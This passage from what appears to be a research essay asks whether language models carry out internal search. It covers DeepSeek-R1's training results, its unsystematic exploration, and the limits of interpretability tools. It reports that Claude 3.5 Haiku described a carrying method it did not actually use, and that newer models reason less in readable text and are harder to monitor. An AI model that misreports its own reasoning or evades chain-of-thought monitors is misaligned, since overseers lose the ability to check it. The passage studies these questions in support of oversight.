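To test this, DeepSeek's researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. That model was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have copied one. After the training it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the conventionally trained version. It could still have learned from people who wrote out their false starts. In that case, human knowledge of how to solve problems entered through the training data, and computation amplified it. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that learned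 search could arise this way.

Model size also mattered. In DeepSeek's first experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, while much larger models improved substantially. This fits the inference's restriction to "sufficiently capable" networks, though the success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that specialized training can partly make up for smaller size.

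### How systematic the reasoning is

DeepSeek-R1 often fails to search systematically, keeping track of what it has tried and covering the remaining possibilities. Its developers say that its reasoning is sometimes not thorough and can get stuck in a wrong line of thought. At least one of 64 independent attempts was correct on 90.0 percent of the AIME problems, about ten points above the model's average on a single attempt. A search that had covered the main alternatives the first time would gain less from starting over. The model also sometimes produces far more reasoning than easy questions need.

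*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) examines exploration in a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1. It repeated known combinations less often than conventional language models did, so it made some use of its record of past attempts. But it spent more attempts on new combinations that failed than people and o1 did.

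These findings concern models from early 2025, and current models are much stronger. The findings are also consistent with useful but unsystematic search, which Wentworth's broad definition would include.

It is harder to know whether the written reasoning produces the answer. The language model that miscounted the pieces on a three-by-three board still chose an optimal move, so the move may not have depended on the written count. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit from a kind of memorized table. When they asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. A written search could likewise be an inaccurate description of the calculation that produced the answer.

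### What researchers can check inside current models

Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, the objector's point that the search runs through readable text will become less reassuring.

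Researchers would then have to look for search in the network's internal activity, and their tools for that are limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they recovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their approximate copy of the model also reused the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so it could miss how the network selects which information to compare.

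The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand fully how networks work. According to Lindsey, this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are among the more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

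Such a monitor might reveal that a model is considering a plan it hasn't mentioned. To establish that the model compares several plans by an internal objective, researchers would need something closer to the analysis of the Sokoban network, which followed the computation from weight to weight. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, about 520,000 times as many as that network.

Cammarata is more optimistic. The working hypothesis of *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable problems with early architectures and tools. If so, researchers could study a model's own neurons without needing an approximate copy of the model. They would still have to work out how those neurons act together over many layers and thousands of tokens. Jenner and colleagues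 knew which future move to look for because they knew the best line of each chess puzzle in advance, but researchers studying a language model's open-ended reasoning usually have no known answer to guide their search.
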